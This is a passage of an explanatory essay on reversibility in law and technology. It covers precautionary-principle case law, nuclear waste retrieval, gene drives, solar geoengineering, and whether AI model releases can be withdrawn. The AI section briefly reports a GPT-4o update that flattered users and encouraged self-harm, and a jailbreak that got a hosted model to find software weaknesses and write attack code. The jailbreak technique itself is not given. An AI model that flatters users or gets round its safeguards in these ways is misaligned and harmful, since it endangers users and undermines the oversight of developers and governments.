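The first condition can be met before any damage has happened, but scientific evidence has to support the threat. Preston listed eight factors for judging how serious or irreversible the threatened damage is, including its geographical scale and duration, and whether people have acceptable means of managing it. The last factor is whether the impacts are reversible and, if so, how long reversal would take and how difficult and expensive it would be. The court therefore treats reversibility as a matter of degree. Because reversibility is one factor among eight, a judge can also avoid reading the condition so literally that any permanent change would meet it, however trivial.

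Read literally, the second condition would always be met, because science never provides "full" certainty. Preston instead required considerable uncertainty, together with what the legal scholar Nicolas de Sadeleer calls "reasonable scientific plausibility". A rigorously formulated hypothesis can qualify even if only a minority of scientists accept it, but speculation can't. Officials should still prevent damage that is nearly certain, but they don't need the precautionary principle to justify doing so.

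Once both conditions are met, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. The decision-maker must assume that the damage will occur unless the developer shows that the threat does not exist or is negligible. The decision-maker still weighs the assumed damage against other considerations, such as the project's economic and social benefits.

Proportionality then limits the response. A more serious, irreversible and uncertain threat justifies more precaution, but the cost of each measure also counts, and the aim is not zero risk. A court might require monitoring, let a project expand only in stages or, if nothing milder would be enough, prohibit it.

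Telstra won because the residents' case failed at the first condition. The court accepted expert evidence that the radiation "would not conceivably cause any adverse biological health effect". According to a case summary by the UN Environment Programme, the emissions met the safety standard and the court found no rational basis for the residents' fears. The burden of proof had not shifted, so Telstra did not have to prove that the antennas were safe, and the court approved them with conditions.

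In 2010 the same court allowed a limestone quarry that threatened stygofauna, small animals that live in groundwater, but required the operator to monitor the animals and change its methods if necessary. In 1993 it had refused a licence for a road project that would have killed giant burrowing frogs, because scientists knew too little about the species. The court noted that better information might justify a licence later, so the refusal could be reversed, whereas the loss of the frogs might have been permanent.

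The legal scholar Jacqueline Peel objects that the plausibility requirement excludes unexpected harms, the kind that led people to adopt the precautionary principle. A court applying the Telstra test to CFCs in 1960 would have found no threat, because scientists had not yet predicted the damage to the ozone layer. Preston replies that the only precaution against a threat nobody can describe would be to ban everything. This is a good reason for a court to keep the requirement, but with it the legal principle deals much better with uncertainty than with ignorance.

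Australian judges disagree about how to read the principle. *A cautious approach to the precautionary principle*, by the law firm Maddocks (2023), describes a federal case about a ring road in Western Australia. Two of the three judges held that approving a road does not "postpone" a protective measure, so the principle did not directly apply to the approval. The official only had to be aware of it and reason consistently with it. The third judge agreed with the result but took an approach closer to Telstra, in which officials treat the uncertain damage as certain. The case concerned a federal statute, but the disputed phrase goes back to Rio.

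### Sunstein's two principles

None of these rules explains why irreversible harm deserves special treatment. Sunstein (2006) offers an explanation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*. His Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies the economists' idea of option value to regulation. The reasoning comes down to five premises:

1. An activity might cause harm that nobody could later undo.
2. Regulators do not know how likely or how large the harm is.
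3. They can expect to know more later.
4. A measure taken now would let them prevent the harm later if it proves serious.
5. The measure costs less than this freedom to choose is worth.

If all five hold, regulators should take the measure. If the third fails, they gain nothing by keeping the choice open.

The second and fifth premises seem to conflict, since regulators who do not know how likely the harm is cannot calculate what keeping the choice open is worth. But a rough estimate is sometimes enough, and the principle is most useful when keeping the choice open is cheap. Suppose a new reservoir will flood the only valley where a wild relative of wheat grows. The plant might one day protect wheat from a disease that would otherwise cost farmers 1 billion euros, and storing its seeds costs 1 million. Storage is worthwhile if the chance of needing the plant is above 0.1%, so botanists who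 put the chance anywhere between 1% and 20% can recommend it. If the seeds could not survive storage, saving the plant would mean giving up the reservoir, at a cost of 100 million. The chance would then have to exceed 10%, and the same botanists could not say whether it does.

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle depends on the size of the possible harm, whether or not regulators expect to learn more about it. If the worst case is catastrophic, regulators should take special precautions against it even if they can't reliably estimate its probability. One reason is that people tend to give too little weight to unlikely but very large losses. Another is that politicians delay precautions that cost money now and have benefits in the distant future. When probabilities are unknown, Sunstein also thinks it can be reasonable to follow the maximin rule, choosing the option whose worst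 outcome is least bad.

A city on a fault may learn nothing more about when the next great earthquake will strike. In that case, the irreversible-harm version of the precautionary principle gives it no reason to act, but the catastrophic-harm version supports strict building codes. Losing a type of wild wheat would be permanent but not catastrophic, so the argument for storing its seeds has to rest on the value of keeping a choice open. Human extinction would fall under both versions, although the irreversible-harm version would still require that waiting brings useful information.

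Maximin needs limits, because it ignores how likely each outcome is and can require enormous spending to avoid an unlikely one. Precautions can also have terrible worst cases. For example, a government might cause a catastrophe by starting a preventive war to avert one.

### When precaution is irreversible too

Sunstein is also the best-known critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that a rule against creating any risk of harm is paralysing. Every option carries some risk, so the rule forbids the activity, regulating it and doing nothing. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

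The problem remains even if the rule is limited to irreversible harm. Suppose the reservoir would also protect a town downstream from floods. The wild wheat may become extinct if the government builds it, and people may drown if it doesn't. A rule against any course that might cause irreversible harm forbids both choices. The World Charter avoids this contradiction only because it covers activities that damage nature, which excludes deaths from a flood that nobody prevented.

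Defenders of the principle can reply that it should apply only to serious and scientifically plausible threats. This removes many conflicts. If the only evidence that the reservoir would harm the plant were a rumour, the threat would fail the Telstra test and the government could build the reservoir. Preston adds that protective measures can have harmful side effects, which is a reason not to impose them for speculative risks. But if botanists and flood engineers both have good evidence, narrowing the principle's scope does not resolve the conflict.

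The government then has to compare its options, including doing nothing. The 2023 amendments require U.S. impact statements to analyse the negative environmental effects of not going ahead. The European Commission's 2000 guidance on precaution also calls for comparing action with inaction. The comparison can reveal a better option, such as higher embankments that protect the town without flooding the valley. If the embankments prove unnecessary, the government will have wasted money, but no lives or species will have been lost.

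Without such an alternative, the comparison has to rest on how large and how likely the losses are. In the reservoir case, both losses are irreversible, and most people would put the townspeople's lives before the plant because of what each loss means.

Another option is to make measures provisional, as the French Charter requires, so that officials can lift them when they know more. The government might put up temporary flood barriers for two years while botanists try to grow the wheat elsewhere. A mistaken provisional measure does less lasting harm than a mistaken permanent one, but delay can itself cause irreversible harm if the barriers fail or if a measure holds back a medicine patients need now.

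A project can also go ahead provisionally under adaptive management, in which the operator monitors the effects and adjusts the project in response. In a 2014 case about salmon farms, New Zealand's Supreme Court required good evidence in advance that this approach would reduce the uncertainty and manage the remaining risk. A South Australian court refused a tuna farm in 1999 because no workable such scheme was available. Monitoring also has to detect damage in time to repair it. If monitoring at the limestone quarry showed that a species had already disappeared, changing how the quarry operated would not bring it back.

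Stirling regards precaution as a way of investigating a technology, and rejects the paralysis objection's assumption that the principle is supposed to select an option. Precaution should lead assessors to consider more kinds of evidence and more alternatives, to look for gaps in their knowledge, and to ask who has to prove what. They can also look for properties that would make an unknown harm hard to undo, such as a substance's tendency to persist or accumulate in the environment.

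CFCs are a case where this could help and the Telstra test would not. Chemists knew that CFCs were unusually stable long before they knew of any danger to the ozone layer. In 1960, that stability would have been a reason to find out where the chemicals went, though it would not have justified a ban. Queensland's policy on firefighting foams, which Preston describes, uses persistence as a criterion. It recommends that users replace persistent fluorinated foams and is more lenient towards foams that break down, although all of them can harm the environment.

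Stirling's view avoids paralysis because a duty to investigate does not forbid anything. But a judge or minister must eventually approve or refuse the reservoir, and even a thorough investigation may not settle that choice. An official can also satisfy a weak version of the duty on paper. In the ring road case, the federal judges accepted a general statement that the official had taken the principle into account, along with its application to one species.

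### Does international law oblige states to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, apply the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They argue that existing rules on AI address narrower dangers, such as threats to privacy and consumer safety, but that states already have an international obligation to address this one. Their argument has three main premises:

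1. Extinction through AI is a real possibility, although scientists do not agree on its probability.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it now covers any existential risk to humanity.
3. The human right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, as well as not to kill them.

Druzin and colleagues conclude that states must regulate AI development and may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for not doing so.

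Extinction would be serious and irreversible, so it would satisfy even the French wording. Whether the threat is scientifically plausible is more open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey measures opinion and does not show how AI would cause such harm. But under de Sadeleer's test, a rigorous hypothesis with minority support is enough, and a court could find that arguments about loss of control over AI meet that standard.

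The second premise is the weakest. A general principle of law can bind states that never signed a treaty on the subject, and international courts have been reluctant to give the precautionary principle that status. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it had that status in a dispute over hormones in beef. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law. The International Court of Justice used the principle in its 2025 opinion on climate change as a guide to interpreting other rules. These cases concerned health and the environment, so applying the principle to AI would be a further step. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours "remain debated".

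Even if the principle were binding, the Rio wording would not establish a duty to regulate. The only excuse it rules out is scientific uncertainty. A government could still refuse to regulate AI for other reasons, good or bad, such as expecting the rules to be ineffective or fearing that a rival country would gain an advantage.

The duty to act would therefore have to come from the right to life. Human rights courts require states to guard against some dangers. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible for deaths in a methane explosion at a rubbish tip, because experts had warned the authorities two years earlier. But the court asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate" risk to people living nearby. Such a risk is hard to show for a catastrophe whose probability and timing nobody can estimate, so the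 argument works only if the precautionary principle lowers the standard of proof.

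## Nuclear waste, gene drives and solar geoengineering judged by reversibility

Laws on irreversible harm mostly specify when officials must be careful, and give much less guidance on how to design technologies that people can later reverse. Engineers have had to work this out for nuclear waste, biologists for gene drives and climate scientists for solar geoengineering. In all three fields, considering reversibility changed how people planned the technology but seldom settled whether to use it.

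### Reversing a decision and retrieving the waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for about 200,000 years. Some countries reprocess it, separating out the uranium and plutonium for reuse, and the remaining waste stays dangerous for about 5,000 years. Most countries with nuclear power plan to put this high-level waste in a repository hundreds of metres underground, where containers, clay and rock would keep it away from people without human supervision.

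The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility and Retrievability (R&R) for the Deep Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Waste* (2011) is the final report of a four-year project on whether people should be able to change their minds about a deep waste repository. In the agency's narrower use of the word, reversibility is the ability in principle to change or reverse decisions made while planning, building and filling a repository. Retrievability is the ability to take waste out after it has been put in place. A government that moves the project to another site before any waste arrives reverses a decision without retrieving anything. Operators who have to bring a faulty container back to the surface need retrievability as well.

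The project also produced a scale showing how much harder waste becomes to retrieve as a repository fills up and closes. The Nuclear Energy Agency tested it with stakeholders in several countries and published it as a leaflet for public discussion.

| Stage | Where the waste is | What retrieval involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | In a store, before disposal | Lifting the package out |
| 2 | In an open disposal cell underground | Running the emplacement machinery in reverse |
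| 3 | In a sealed cell | Removing the seal first |
| 4 | In a sealed section of the repository | Digging out the filled access tunnels |
| 5 | In a closed repository | Sinking new shafts from the surface |
| 6 | Underground in the distant future | Mining the waste itself, because the packages have decayed |

With each stage of closing a nuclear waste repository, retrieving the waste costs more and safety depends less on people. An open repository needs pumps, ventilation and guards, while a closed one should stay safe even if everybody forgets about it. Sealing a tunnel therefore reduces retrievability but protects against the failure of later institutions.

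Bergen examines the agency's four reasons for keeping the waste retrievable. Later generations may want the uranium and plutonium in spent fuel, or may learn to make the waste less harmful. The repository may perform worse than expected. Public attitudes may also change, and people may accept a repository more readily if its builders can still correct mistakes.

Yannick Barthe, whom Bergen cites, saw a problem with the timing, because the first three reasons for retrievability grow stronger over the centuries while retrieval becomes harder. If a repository closed after 100 years and engineers found a way to destroy the waste 50 years later, the first people with a good reason to retrieve it would have to sink new shafts.

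### Cigéo and the French laws

In France, a 2006 law allowed a deep repository for nuclear waste only if it stays reversible for at least 100 years, and let only Parliament decide to close it. A 2016 law defined reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reassess earlier choices and manage the waste differently. This definition covers more than retrieving waste, since a later government could leave the existing packages underground and send the rest elsewhere.

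The 2016 law also requires Andra, France's radioactive waste agency, to build gradually and keep the design adaptable. Operation must begin with a pilot phase in which Andra tests retrieving waste packages, and reversibility must be reviewed at least every five years.

Andra's planned repository, Cigéo, would lie about 500 metres below ground near Bure in eastern France and hold some 83,000 cubic metres of waste. Andra applied for permission in January 2023. In November 2025 the nuclear safety regulator, ASNR, concluded that the application could go to a public inquiry. Andra must still add to its safety demonstration before commissioning, and commissioning will cover only the pilot phase, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator approves safety case for French repository*.

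The inquiry ran from May to July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions. nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026) reports that the inquiry's five commissioners gave a favourable opinion in August, with two reservations about the ability to change course. They asked for stronger parliamentary oversight of the pilot phase, including its limits in time and space, and for follow-up reviews devoted to reversibility. The government now has to decide. The Autorité environnementale, which assesses the environmental side of large projects, says the decree is planned for 2028. The first waste would arrive in 2050.

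Some politicians have doubted that Cigéo would be reversible in practice. A 2018 parliamentary inquiry, the Commission d'enquête sur la sûreté nucléaire, quoted Nicolas Hulot, then environment minister, who did not think that Andra had fully established reversibility on the technical side. The inquiry's members were also doubtful after visiting Andra's site. The retrieval tests in the pilot phase should provide better evidence, although they will cover only the early stages of the scale, before large parts of the repository are sealed.

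Cigéo is the only French nuclear installation that needs a further decision by Parliament to continue after it has been authorised, according to ANCCLI (2025), the national association of the local committees that monitor nuclear sites. This gives France a formal opportunity to stop, but Parliament will vote only after the first phase of construction, which the state expects to cost 9.7 billion euros out of a total of 33.4 billion before tax. If Parliament refuses, France will still have the waste and need another plan for it.

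Participants at a workshop described in ANCCLI (2026) wanted the periodic reviews to reassess the evidence for reversibility, inform Parliament and involve the public. The reviews could also check how far research on alternatives has come, since Parliament can't switch to one that hasn't been developed.

### How the United States became locked in to deep disposal

On 22 October 2026, Finland granted an operating licence to the world's first deep repository for spent fuel, 22 years after construction began (Andra, *Finlande*, 2026). American advisers had recommended deep disposal almost seventy years before that licence, yet the United States still has no working repository for high-level waste. Bergen uses the American history to show that a technology can become locked in before a working example of it exists.

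In 1957 a National Research Council committee judged disposal in deep salt deposits the most promising method for nuclear waste, and expected to leave the waste there "without concern for its recovery". The Atomic Energy Commission adopted this method and saw little need to study others systematically. In 1970 it proposed a first full-scale site in Lyons, Kansas, but it dropped the plan two years later, partly because of the many holes drilled there in search of oil and gas.

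The commission then proposed storing the waste at the surface, where operators could easily retrieve it. Opponents feared that the stores would become cheap permanent dumps, and the government dropped the idea in 1975. Officials also compared deep disposal with burying waste in the seabed or under ice sheets, sending it into space, and transmuting its long-lived radioactive elements into shorter-lived ones.

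In 1977 President Carter postponed commercial reprocessing indefinitely because it could help spread nuclear weapons. This left the country with more waste to dispose of, which would also stay dangerous for longer. As the need for disposal grew more urgent, policy favoured deep disposal, the method with the most research behind it. A 1982 law aimed to have repositories open by 1998, and in 1987 Congress limited the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration later abandoned that site, but a federal commission still recommended deep disposal in 2012.

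Bergen attributes this persistence to many small commitments that were hard to undo. Some were physical, such as test sites and solidified waste, while others were laws, research programmes or the conviction that dealing with waste safely means containing it. Each commitment made it a little easier to choose deep disposal again and left less money and attention for alternatives.

The United States may also have kept choosing deep disposal because it is the best option. Bergen replies that the alternatives look unrealistic partly because so few people worked on them, but admits that nobody can prove what the government would have done if a better one had been available. The history is good evidence that the government could not have switched quickly, but much weaker evidence that more research would have produced an alternative worth switching to.

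Making the waste retrievable made individual packages easier to take back but left the policy of deep disposal as hard to change as before. A federal review group recommended in 1978 that operators should be able to retrieve waste during an initial period. In Bergen's view, such provisions helped deep disposal meet new demands and so made the search for alternatives seem less pressing.

### Gene drives that spread, fade or overwrite

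Unlike a nuclear waste repository, which stays in place, a gene drive is a genetic change that biologists design to spread through a wild population, for example to make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. Normally, an animal passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half of its offspring, so a rare new gene tends to stay rare unless it helps its carriers. Many drives use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to ensure that nearly all offspring inherit the drive. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the drive cuts the matching chromosome, and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it.

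Let *q* be the share of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and *e* the fraction of normal copies that the drive converts in animals with one copy of each kind. If the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, its share in the next generation is

*q*′ = *q* × [1 + *e* × (1 − *q*)]

With *e* at 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% rises to 1.9% after one generation, 25% after five and 98% after nine. Many insects go through that many generations in a year. Real drives usually spread less smoothly, because they may weaken their carriers and some animals develop resistance. Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018) tested a drive that sterilises female malaria mosquitoes carrying two copies of it. The drive still reached every caged insect within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations then died out.

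A self-sustaining drive of this kind fails the stopping condition almost as soon as enough animals carrying it are in the wild, so biologists have designed drives that need continued human support.

A daisy-chain drive, which Noble, Min and colleagues described in 2019, has several parts in different places in the genome. In a three-part version, part C makes the cell copy part B, and part B makes it copy part A, which carries the desired trait. Nothing makes the cell copy C, so C becomes rarer as its carriers mate with wild animals. Without C, the cell no longer copies B, so B becomes rarer too, and eventually so does A.

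Threshold drives are limited differently, because they spread only where they are already common. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and 800 of the 1,000 insects in a valley carry the drive. Releasing slightly more than 600 unmodified insects would bring the share below half, and the drive would decline by itself. This comes unusually close to restoring the original genes, but if the insect is a pest, people in the valley would have to accept hundreds more of them.

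| Design | How it spreads | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sustaining | From a small release, possibly throughout the species | With a countermeasure that has to spread as well |
| Daisy-chain | For a limited number of generations | By making no further releases |
| Threshold | Only where it is common | By releasing enough unmodified animals |
| Reversal drive | By converting the first drive | With a further countermeasure, if it causes problems itself |

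A reversal drive is a second gene drive that cuts out the first and copies itself into its place. If the first drive disabled a gene, the second can carry a working version, so the animals regain the lost trait. Esvelt, Smidler and colleagues proposed this in 2014 as a way to correct mistakes, but noted that it would not necessarily reverse ecological changes that had already happened.

Even if a reversal drive removes the unwanted trait, it does not restore the original population, because the animals still carry the reversal drive, including the gene for its cutting enzyme. The first drive may also survive in places. In a mathematical model, Vella, Gunning and colleagues (2017) found that the two drives and unmodified animals could sometimes persist together, or become more and less common in cycles. The result depended on when people released animals carrying the reversal drive and how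 many they released.

If the first drive had reduced the population, much of its genetic variety might be gone, and competing species might have moved in. If a local population had died out, no animals would be left to spread the reversal drive, and people would have to bring in others from elsewhere. In Bergen's terms, a reversal drive can reconstruct a gene, but the undoing condition for a gene drive also covers the population and the species that depend on it.

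These concerns affected research funding and scientists' advice. In 2017 the American military research agency DARPA announced $65 million for work on controlling and reversing gene editing, including gene drives. That year Esvelt and Gemmell, in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, compared releasing a standard self-sustaining drive to creating a new invasive species. New Zealand, for instance, wants to get rid of brushtail possums, which are native to Australia. A few possums carrying a drive could cross the sea and take it to Australia, which wants to keep the species.

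How easily a government can stop a genetic modification from spreading depends heavily on the modification's design. In August 2025, Burkina Faso ordered Target Malaria, a research group that hopes eventually to use gene drives, to end its work in the country shortly after the group had released modified male mosquitoes. These mosquitoes carried no gene drive, so their modification could be expected to disappear once the releases ended. The same order would have done little against a self-sustaining drive, which can keep spreading without further releases.

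### Stopping solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space. In the most studied method, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it would form tiny reflective droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo formed such droplets and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius. The droplets fall out of the atmosphere within a few years, so a government could end the programme just by grounding its aircraft.

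But the droplets only mask warming, because the carbon dioxide that causes it stays in the air. If emissions continue, the masked warming grows every year. When the injections stop, much of it appears within a decade or two, which climate scientists call termination shock.

*Transient climate–carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering* (Matthews and Caldeira, 2007) found that abruptly stopping geoengineering could cause warming of up to about 4 °C per decade, 20 times the rate of roughly 0.2 °C per decade at the time of the study. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013) compared 11 climate models in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year while geoengineering held back the warming for 50 years. All 11 showed rapid warming after the geoengineering stopped.

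Trisos, Amatulli and colleagues (2018) modelled a programme that released 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for 50 years and then ended suddenly. They calculated that plants and animals would then have to move at a median speed of more than 10 kilometres a year to stay at the same temperature, which is far faster than most trees could manage.

The size of the shock depends mainly on how much warming the programme has been offsetting. A rough calculation illustrates this, assuming that other warming continues at 0.2 °C per decade and that two thirds of the offset warming returns in the first decade after an abrupt stop. It also assumes that the offset warming returns evenly over a 50-year phase-out.

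| Hidden warming | First decade after an abrupt stop | Each decade of a 50-year phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 °C | 0.4 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 1 °C | 0.9 °C | 0.4 °C |
| 2 °C | 1.5 °C | 0.6 °C |

A government that discovered a serious side effect after one year could therefore stop at little risk. After fifty years of rising emissions, it could still ground the aircraft in a day, but stopping so suddenly might do more harm than the side effect. To stop safely, it would have to reduce the injections over decades, and preferably remove carbon dioxide from the air at the same time. An assessor who considered only whether the injections could be stopped quickly would miss this difference, because they could be in both cases.

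*The risk of termination shock from solar geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that people have overestimated the danger. An accident or attack would cause a shock only if nobody resumed the injections for many months, and spare aircraft and an agreement among a few powerful countries could prevent such a long interruption. This is a good answer to the fear of an accidental stop, but it helps less if people want to stop because the programme is doing harm. The same spare equipment and agreement could make the programme harder for its opponents to end.

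These findings favour small programmes that offset little warming, combined with deep cuts in emissions and a plan for phasing the programmes out. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended that any research programme on solar geoengineering include "exit ramps", meaning criteria and procedures for ending it. But the reversibility criterion does not clearly favour rejecting the technology, since unchecked warming also causes irreversible losses, such as extinctions, and a limited programme might prevent some of them.

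### Bergen's three dilemmas

Bergen identified three dilemmas in the demand for reversible technology. The first is that the stopping and undoing conditions can conflict. His example is partitioning and transmutation, in which engineers would separate the longest-lived elements from nuclear waste and turn them into shorter-lived ones. In theory, the remaining waste would stay dangerous for as little as 500 to 1,000 years. This would partly eliminate the source of the problem, which deep disposal only contains.

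But transmutation would need expensive plants and complex infrastructure, which a country would find hard to abandon once it had built them. The country would still need somewhere to contain the remaining waste. Bergen calls this conflict the reversibility paradox, and sees no common scale for comparing a shorter-lived hazard with a deeper lock-in. Reversal drives raise a similar difficulty, because people would try to undo one self-spreading technology by releasing another.

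The second dilemma is practical. What makes a technology work well can also make it harder to stop, as with the nuclear power programmes. A daisy-chain drive is easier to stop than a self-sustaining one because it fades, but for the same reason it would need repeated releases to protect a large region from malaria. Bergen concludes that maximising reversibility would often make a technology less effective, so designers have to decide how much reversibility is worth having.

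The third dilemma is ethical, and Bergen draws it from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. People need technology to meet their responsibilities to others, but no technology serves everyone, so the people it doesn't serve must be able to challenge and change it. Bergen gives no rule for balancing these demands. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. If a self-sustaining gene drive would save many more lives than one that fades, those lives have to be weighed against its irreversibility.

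The generation that used nuclear electricity owes its descendants protection from the waste, which is a reason to close the repository. It also owes them a say in what happens to the waste, which is a reason to keep the waste retrievable. A repository that stayed open for 300 years would preserve their choice, but they would have to pay for the pumps, guards and repairs whether or not they wanted that choice.

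## Whether an AI model's release can be undone

The design of a waste repository or a gene drive largely determines what people can undo later. For an AI model, this also depends heavily on who the developer allows to use the finished model and in what form.

### Forms of release

A developer usually starts by using a model internally. It can switch the model off for all its staff at any time, but code they wrote with the model's help will stay in the company's products. The developer may then give access to a few partners, offer the model to the public as a hosted service, send the weights to approved applicants, or publish them. The first three rows of the table assume that nobody has stolen the weights.

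| Form of release | What the developer can still stop | What it can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use | Much of what its own staff did with the model |
| Hosted, for chosen partners | All use | Faults in the model, and some effects if the partners help |
| Hosted, for the public | All use | Faults in the model, but few effects of past answers |
| Weights for approved applicants | New downloads | Little, unless every recipient deletes its copy |
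| Open weights | Its own downloads and support | Almost nothing in copies already made |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI rolled it back to the previous version. Later that year the company published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. By March 2026 people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not roll it back as it had GPT-4o.

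The developer of an open-weight model can still make it much harder to get by taking down its download page, if distributors do the same. The largest models also need more computing power than most users have. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computers. If every large hosting company dropped a model that large, most customers would lose access to it, but a government or criminal group with its own servers would not.

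Licences are a weaker means of control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their licence prohibited. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* points out that developers also have no practical way to shut down products that others have built on their weights.

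Engineers are looking for forms of release between publishing a model's weights and keeping them private. In a split deployment, users download most of the model while the developer keeps the rest on its own servers, so the developer can still disable every copy by disconnecting it. Casper and colleagues consider this slow and warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer could also publish a model in encrypted form and keep control of the encryption that users need to query it. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, which is far fewer than the 1.5 billion in GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

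### Staged release since GPT-2

GPT-2 is also the best-known early example of staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches what happens. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the largest one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, but after each one it could still withhold the next version. By August, however, two graduate students had published their own replica of the full model, so withholding the original for another three months probably did little to protect people.

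Developers now vary who has access to a model more often than they vary its size. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Another Chinese company, Z.ai, gave safety as a reason for releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 after the hosted version. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly doing this (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026).

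A hosted stage has quasi-option value only if the developer might act on what it learns. Twelve days leaves little time to discover a danger, and a company that has already announced the publication date will find it awkward to change its mind. The hosted stage can also test the wrong thing, because it shows the developer how people use the model with safeguards running, and after publication some of them will use it without safeguards. Casper and colleagues therefore see a case for letting outsiders adapt the model with few restrictions during the hosted stage, so that the developer can observe realistic misuse while still able to stop it.

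Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it tested how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company postponed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests. Its staff trained a version to carry out malicious tasks and concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

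Companies that never publish their weights also release models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software first. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to any customer, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

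### Withdrawing a hosted model and bringing it back

Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had set up a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the log in his blog entry on the statement (2026) shows the first failed request at 9:59 that evening, less than five hours after the order.

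The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, produce code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic objected that such a narrow finding did not justify recalling a model it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the models came back. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Fable 5 returned for customers around the world the next day. The restored service differed slightly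 because the new filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

The episode is good evidence that hosted models can meet the stopping condition. A government that can restore a model within weeks can justify acting on weaker evidence than it would need for a permanent ban, since users lose less than three weeks of access if it is wrong. But the order was meant only for foreigners and shut out Americans too. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days, so few customers could have come to rely on it.

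After a model is stopped, people may also still be able to do the same things with other models. Every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the Amazon researchers' demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, attackers who wanted that particular code could have got it from another model throughout the 19 days.

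### What a withdrawal leaves behind

OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025 prevented further bad answers but did not change what users had already done on the model's advice. A provider can repair such effects only if it knows about them. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Records like these could help a provider find and warn the people who received a harmful answer, though keeping them somewhat reduces users' privacy. Developers of open-weight models have no comparable record of most use.

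Theft and leaks can turn any of the more cautious forms of release into the least cautious one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights on a public forum, which made the release close to an open one. Stolen weights are harder to deal with in one respect, because if the thief keeps them secret, nobody else can study them and prepare.

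A competitor can also imitate a hosted model without obtaining its weights, by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. This method is known as distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford used it to build a small model called Alpaca for less than $600, with 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Such a copy is usually weaker than the original, but it keeps working even if the developer withdraws the original.

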